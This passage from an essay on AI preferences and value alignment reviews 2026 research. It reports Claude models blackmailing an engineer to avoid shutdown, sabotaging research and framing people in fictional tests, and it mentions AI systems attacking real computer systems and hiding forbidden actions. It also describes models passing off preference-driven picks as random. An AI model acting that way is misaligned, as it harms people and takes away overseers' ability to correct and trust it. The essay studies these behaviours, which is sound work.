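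Still, instability doesn't show that a model has no preferences, since people's choices also depend on context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Similar cues affect people. A student may also write an essay defending a view she would never act on. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a new context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects.

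### Whether models act on their preferences

Someone who wants money will often work harder for more of it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do something similar. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted an average of 94.4% of unseen choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. AI judges who didn't know the outcome compared the entries. In 51.2% of comparisons, the judges preferred the entry written for an outcome the model ranked highly, which is no better than chance. When the models were told how important it was to do well, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work and the judges could tell.

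Harmful consequences did make a difference. Entries written to fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the result may reflect a learned aversion to harmful requests rather than a general concern for outcomes.

Models' preferences predict the advice they give. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) measured five models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, all five models' recommendations closely matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, and all five refused more often when asked about recipients they preferred less. On reading questions, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred recipient stood to gain, but one showed the opposite pattern. Preferences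 had no detectable effect on complex, multi-step tasks. The high correlations for advice are less surprising than they seem, because asking a model which recipient it prefers is nearly the same as asking it which one to give to.

A preference is stronger evidence of what a model values when it affects an answer it should have nothing to do with. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had elsewhere said they preferred, even when they could have used a clock to choose randomly, and they mostly presented the choice as random. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which suggests that Zhou and Ackerman's result may not hold for every task.

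*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) compared models' answers on standard preference tests with their choices in strategic games. The models appeared more concerned about the other player's payoff and the environment in the tests than in the games. A developer who relied on the tests would therefore expect more generosity than the models show when they have something to gain.

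### Preferences about tasks

Anthropic tests which tasks its models prefer. *Task Preferences*, an unofficial summary of part of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes pairwise choices among 3,600 invented tasks. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether a model preferred it. Mythos Preview's choices were more closely associated with difficulty than those of any other model tested, and it was the first to show a significant preference for tasks that allow more autonomy.

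An independent version of the test, *do llms have stable preferences*, includes the option "Do nothing" and, like Anthropic, sets its rating to 0. A positive rating then means the model tends to choose the task over doing nothing. A ranking of tasks alone couldn't show this, since a model might prefer one task to another and still choose to do neither.

Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so we would expect them to prefer helpful, harmless tasks. That preference is still real, just as Anna's taste for yoghurt is real even though her assistant gave it to her. But training may also teach a model what to say about itself. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's welfare findings for that later model rest on test questions, which the model seems to be getting better at answering in the right way. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, Mythos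 Preview told Anthropic's welfare team that the assessments could not be trusted. The same doubt applies to that remark, since the model made it during an assessment.

### A disposition, a reason or a desire

A utility function would perfectly fit the choices of Quinn's man with the radios. He would choose three radios playing over two, and two over one, whatever order the options were listed in. His choices would never form a cycle, and the number of radios playing would predict all of them. Yet Quinn thinks the man has no reason to turn on any of the radios. So the fact that a utility function fits someone's choices doesn't show whether they come from a bare disposition or from a preference that rests on reasons or a desire that supplies reasons.

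If a model's preference reflects reasons, it should change when the apparent reasons change. Mazeika and colleagues tested something close to this with 20 simple scenarios. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard for it and a 20% chance if he doesn't. Larger models' utilities for working hard were closer to those implied by the utilities of the possible results, as they would be if the models valued the work as a means. The match was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. But a model could also prefer hard work because it learned from human writing that hard work is good. The evidence would be stronger if the model stopped preferring hard work after reading that Bob's boss promotes only lazy people.

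A model can also respond to a bad reason. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models learned that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. The larger number could explain that choice, but the models went on to favour the first currency. In its explanations, ChatGPT-4o always inferred that people preferred that currency. If the explanations are accurate, its choices were based on what Tanyi calls a conceived reason. If it made them up afterwards, the choices may have been mere imitation. Telling the model that the currencies were worth the same would help to show which, because a preference based on that inference should then disappear.

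The evidence needed to show that a model has desires that supply reasons depends on what such desires are. Smithies and Weiss think they must involve feeling. *Model Welfare*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model's preferences correlated with readings from "emotion probes", which detect representations of emotions in its internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues could likewise predict larger models' utilities from their internal activity. These results suggest that the preferences have some basis inside the model, but representing an emotion is different from feeling it. A model would presumably also represent delight when writing a story about a delighted child.

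A desire-based theorist who doesn't require feeling might instead ask whether the state motivates the model. Zhou and Ackerman's results are evidence that it doesn't for the outcomes they tested, while the supposedly random choices of activities are slight evidence that it does. But even if a model wants the user to go cycling, and this gives the model a reason to recommend it, the user asked for a random choice. The model's desire would therefore explain the recommendation without giving the user any reason to cycle.

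On the value-based view, even a felt desire would not by itself be a reason to act. A fall in poverty is worth preferring whether or not a model prefers it. If a model could enjoy some tasks and suffer during others, its enjoyment and suffering would be reasons, and its preferences would at most be evidence of those experiences.

### Whether the preferences matter morally

According to *Task Preferences*, if a model's preferences are genuine, satisfying or frustrating them could matter for its welfare. *Model Welfare* reports that Anthropic is deeply uncertain about this possibility but takes it seriously, partly because distress might cause a model to misbehave. The desire theory of welfare supports this concern because it implies that a model that wants things can be worse off when it doesn't get them, whatever it is made of.

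Other researchers doubt that models have any preferences to satisfy. Khan and colleagues think models largely construct their answers in response to how they are asked. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that a model has any incentive to bring about what it chooses. These objections to the evidence don't show that an AI model's preferences could never matter. But if a preference is only a disposition to output "A", frustrating that preference seems no worse than unplugging Chang's drinks machine.

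On Darwall's account, an adult's dislike of broccoli gives other people reasons to act because of her dignity. If he is right, a model's preferences would give us reasons of this kind only if the model already had a similar standing, and no test of its preferences could establish that it does.

Even a bare disposition can still harm people. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 how likely the AI bubble was to burst, on behalf of a user considering investing in an AI company. Claude gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose the influence. An investor who relied on the answer could lose money whether or not Claude wants Anthropic to prosper.

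## Would it be better to teach machines reasons than preferences?

Suppose Anna asks her assistant to book a restaurant where she can catch up with an old friend. Her past bookings show where she usually eats, but not what matters to her this evening. Some researchers think AI systems would serve people better if they learned the reasons behind people's choices. Others would limit how far a system may follow preferences.

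### From reasons to a choice

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. First the person judges each option separately by each thing she cares about. Then she weighs those judgments against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally she acts on the resulting ranking.

Suppose Anna cares about good food and a quiet room, and judges three places as follows.

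| | Food | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Bistro | 5 | 2 |
| Café | 4 | 4 |
| Pub | 3 | 1 |

The pub comes last, because the other two both have better food and are quieter. To rank the bistro against the café, Anna has to weigh food against quiet, and she may find that she can't. If she picks the bistro anyway, the model can record her choice without also recording that she thinks the bistro is better.

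If the bistro's chef leaves and its food score drops to 1, the café becomes better on both food and quiet. A system that knew the separate scores could then recommend the café without knowing how Anna weighs the two. A system that had learned only that she chose the bistro would keep recommending it.

Judging whether an answer is helpful is much harder than judging noise, because it requires working out what the person is trying to do and whether the answer brings them closer to doing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models, which have learned how people use words like "helpful", could approximate such judgments as part of a more structured model. They offer the three stages as a description of how people decide, not as a design for AI systems, and accept that people often skip them and act from habit.

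Like Dietrich and List's model, this one leaves open whether everything that motivates a person is a reason. For example, Anna's mere liking for the café's blue chairs could enter at the first stage alongside her judgment that the café is quiet.

### The norms of a role

Knowing Anna's reasons would not settle what her assistant should do, because some of what she has reason to want is not the assistant's job to provide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with the norms of their social roles instead of anyone's preferences. A narrow tool would follow standards specific to its task, while a general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these norms.

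A waiter's role shows how this might work. The role requires him to bring the fish a customer orders, but also to warn her if the dish contains something she is allergic to, and it forbids him to give her another table's dinner. Her preference matters because of his role, which also limits what her preference can justify.

Negotiation would let people agree on norms without agreeing on what is good. But they would presumably accept or reject a norm partly because of what they want, so preferences would still help determine the norms. A desire-based theorist may see nothing wrong with that, but a value-based theorist will ask what happens when everyone agrees on a bad norm.

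### Preferences, text and structured models

*Full-Stack Alignment* contrasts three ways of representing values: as preferences, as plain text, and in structured models that record why something matters. Written principles can mention reasons, which seems to make them better than preferences, but they can still leave open what to do. For example, a developer's instruction to be helpful doesn't settle how a chatbot should respond when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could help by giving the answers, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the ideas without solving the problems.

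A structured model would also record how helpfulness relates to other things, such as learning and integrity. If helping the student matters because it lets the student understand the subject, handing over the answers doesn't help.

*Full-Stack Alignment* compares such models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what anyone should say. A designer might accept something as a value only if people regard it as part of living well and not just as a means, and as a norm only if some community really follows it. The designer might also check whether a new value corrects an error in the one it replaces, which would help distinguish moral progress from mere change.

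These models are far less developed than the methods they would replace. *Full-Stack Alignment* itself calls them "still mostly theoretical" and notes that few implementations exist. We know many of the faults of learning from preferences because developers have used it widely, but they have used structured models too little for us to know how those might fail.

The structured models are designed partly to distinguish values from tastes, passing fads and addictions. On the hybrid view, discarding all the tastes would be a mistake. Anna's liking for chocolate may give her a reason to order it even though chocolate is no part of her idea of living well. A system could store likings separately from values, use them to decide between two equally good desserts, and ignore them when choosing a medicine. This would also keep the learner from recording a whim as a difference in value, as it did with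 the shoppers who chose one heater on a whim.

### A trial with 500 people

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe an early trial of a structured model. All three also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, which presents the trial as a case study. They define values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. If Anna wants a restaurant that is open and suits an intimate conversation, only the second criterion expresses a value, because being open has nothing to do with what she cherishes.

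Their method, moral graph elicitation, works as follows.

1. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI model should respond to a particular request. It asks what they have paid attention to when making meaningful choices of their own.
2. The chatbot summarises each person's answers on a "values card", which lists what the person attends to and leaves out anything that matters only as a means.
3. Participants compare pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that context. One value is wiser than another if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. For example, it might show when to put honesty before tact.
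4. The judgments form a "moral graph", which links each value to the ones people consider wiser.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

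The results show that people with opposing views can accept the process. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model to future work, so they haven't tested whether the process would make an AI model behave better.

People may also accept the graph partly because the interviews soften their disagreements. If someone gives "abortion is murder" as a value, the chatbot asks about choices the person has made. Someone who wanted to quote the Bible to the girl might end up with a card about helping her consult people with more life experience. Opponents can more easily accept that card, but it leaves out the claim that abortion is wrong, which was the pregnant woman's reason in Darwall's example.

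### Training on explanations

Developers can also put reasons into a model's training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether a model learns more from examples of good behaviour when they come with explanations. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further, then measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

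They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant resisted the temptation. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be honest and respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. These responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation. A third dataset contained only dilemmas faced by users, who asked the assistant for advice and received thoughtful answers in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

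| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas resembling the test. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. This result is more informative, because a model can do well on a test by learning to handle cases like those in it.

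Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. In other experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

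The responses with ethical reasoning may also have been better in other ways. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice dataset to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. So advice about ethics isn't enough by itself, but the rewriting could have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons for them. A stricter test would keep every action the same and replace the good explanations with irrelevant ones of equal length. "Reasoning" here means the explanation the model gives the user, not the thinking it does before it answers.

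Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two findings are compatible, because explanations can generalise better than bare examples and still not generalise well enough. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods evidently haven't solved the problem.

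These experiments test how models learn, not whether desires supply reasons. A child may remember a rule better when a parent explains it, even if the explanation is false. Similarly, a model might learn to avoid blackmail equally well whether the explanation is that blackmail wrongs the victim or that it frustrates the victim's desires.

### Limits on what preferences can decide

In their position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose restricting preferences instead of replacing them. They want AI systems to aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

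It matters that these are constraints and not further goals. Suppose Anna is training for a marathon and has a 60% chance of finishing if her assistant is frank about her fitness, but a 70% chance if it exaggerates. An assistant that cared only about the outcome would exaggerate. One that weighed honesty against the outcome would exaggerate whenever the lie helped enough. An assistant with honesty as a constraint may choose its emphasis carefully, as a tactful doctor would, but may not lie to her, however much the lie would help.

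Within these limits, a system's behavior would still depend a great deal on people's preferences. It should adapt to their language and customs, and to real disagreements about how to live, such as how to weigh family against independence. But it should not help someone arrange a bribe just because bribery is normal where they live.

Kazeev and Phan support this with surveys of what people around the world accept. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through connections is common, but this is weak evidence of acceptance because people who resent the practice would say so too. Stronger evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan see such attitudes as rational adaptations to bad institutions, which makes the attitudes resemble the adaptive preferences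 Nussbaum discusses.

The four standards also exclude less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly, and they don't want AI systems to endorse that view. Accuracy would require a system to tell parents about the harm. But hitting children at home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions, and none of the standards implies that hurting a child is wrong. Kazeev and Phan allow for further safety limits on lawful but harmful answers, though those limits need a separate justification.

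Competence doesn't replace preferences either, because a system is competent only relative to some goal. Advice about education could aim at higher earnings, independence or a more cohesive society. For Kazeev and Phan, which outcome counts depends on the user's goal. If someone's goal is to count blades of grass, a competent assistant will help them do it.

### In defence of preferences

A defender of preferences can doubt that people know their own reasons. Anna may say that she likes the bistro for its food when she really goes because a waiter there flirts with her. An assistant that believed her might send her to a restaurant across town with better food, while one that followed her choices would book the bistro. Chang's "rationalizers", who find reasons for things that already attract them, would mislead an assistant in the same way.

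Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that reasons can justify people's actions even if they don't cause them, and that a system could look for what would justify a choice. This may satisfy a value-based theorist, since the food may be a good reason to go even if it isn't Anna's reason. But on the desire-based view, her attraction to the waiter may be the source of her reason to go, and her remarks about the food would hide it.

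Klingefjord and colleagues think values are harder to fake than slogans, because only someone who has lived by a value knows what to pay attention to when acting on it. But people might accept a description that the interviewing chatbot suggests. *Full-Stack Alignment* raises this worry about values written as text, since after a long conversation it becomes hard to separate what a user wanted from what the AI system proposed.

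Teaching machines reasons also requires someone to choose which reasons count. Klingefjord and colleagues exclude instrumental criteria, and Kazeev and Phan pick four standards that they admit come from a particular tradition. A system that learns people's preferences seems to leave such choices to those people.

*Full-Stack Alignment* answers that learning preferences requires similar choices. Nobody can ask about every pair of options, and finding out whether someone values integrity requires knowing to ask about cases where truth conflicts with kindness. Kazeev and Phan add that, in practice, the preferences that count are those of the raters a company could afford to hire. Both points are correct, but they don't make the two approaches equally intrusive. A designer who rules out a kind of reason may ignore what Anna has plainly said, which is more intrusive than failing to learn something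 about her by asking the wrong questions.

Written values are often too vague to apply. An earlier public exercise to write principles for an AI model produced "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Values cards are more specific. Klingefjord and colleagues show how "honesty" can become several different cards, including one about matching one's claims to the evidence and another about speaking from the heart. But a developer would still have to decide whether a particular answer counts as speaking from the heart. A rater's choice between two actual answers shows clearly which one the rater picked, but the developer has to interpret that choice as soon as a user asks something else.

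Perhaps the most serious worry is paternalism. If Anna's preferences are only evidence of her reasons, an assistant might decide that it has better evidence and order her a salad. Kazeev and Phan's honesty constraint would stop it from telling her that the kitchen had run out of chips, but not from refusing to order them. Someone who rejects the desire-based view can still object to the salad, either because, as Darwall argues, respect for an adult requires leaving such choices to her, or because a good assistant's role is to order what she asks for. These answers protect Anna's preferences about her own dinner much more than her preferences about how other people should live, and a defender of preferences has to explain why the latter deserve more protection.

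Finally, people's preferences help to check whether a system has understood their reasons. Klingefjord and colleagues judged their method partly by asking participants whether it was fair, and built the graph from comparisons of which value was wiser. Some standards don't need this check, since a forecast is accurate or not whatever anyone thinks of it. But approval is among the best evidence of whether a system has understood what someone cares about, even though people also approve of flattery. The check has to continue because people change and a record of their reasons can become outdated, as the assistants' records of values do in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. If Anna comes home from the quiet café wishing she had gone to the bistro, her assistant has probably misunderstood something about the evening, even if it chose the café for the reasons she gave.
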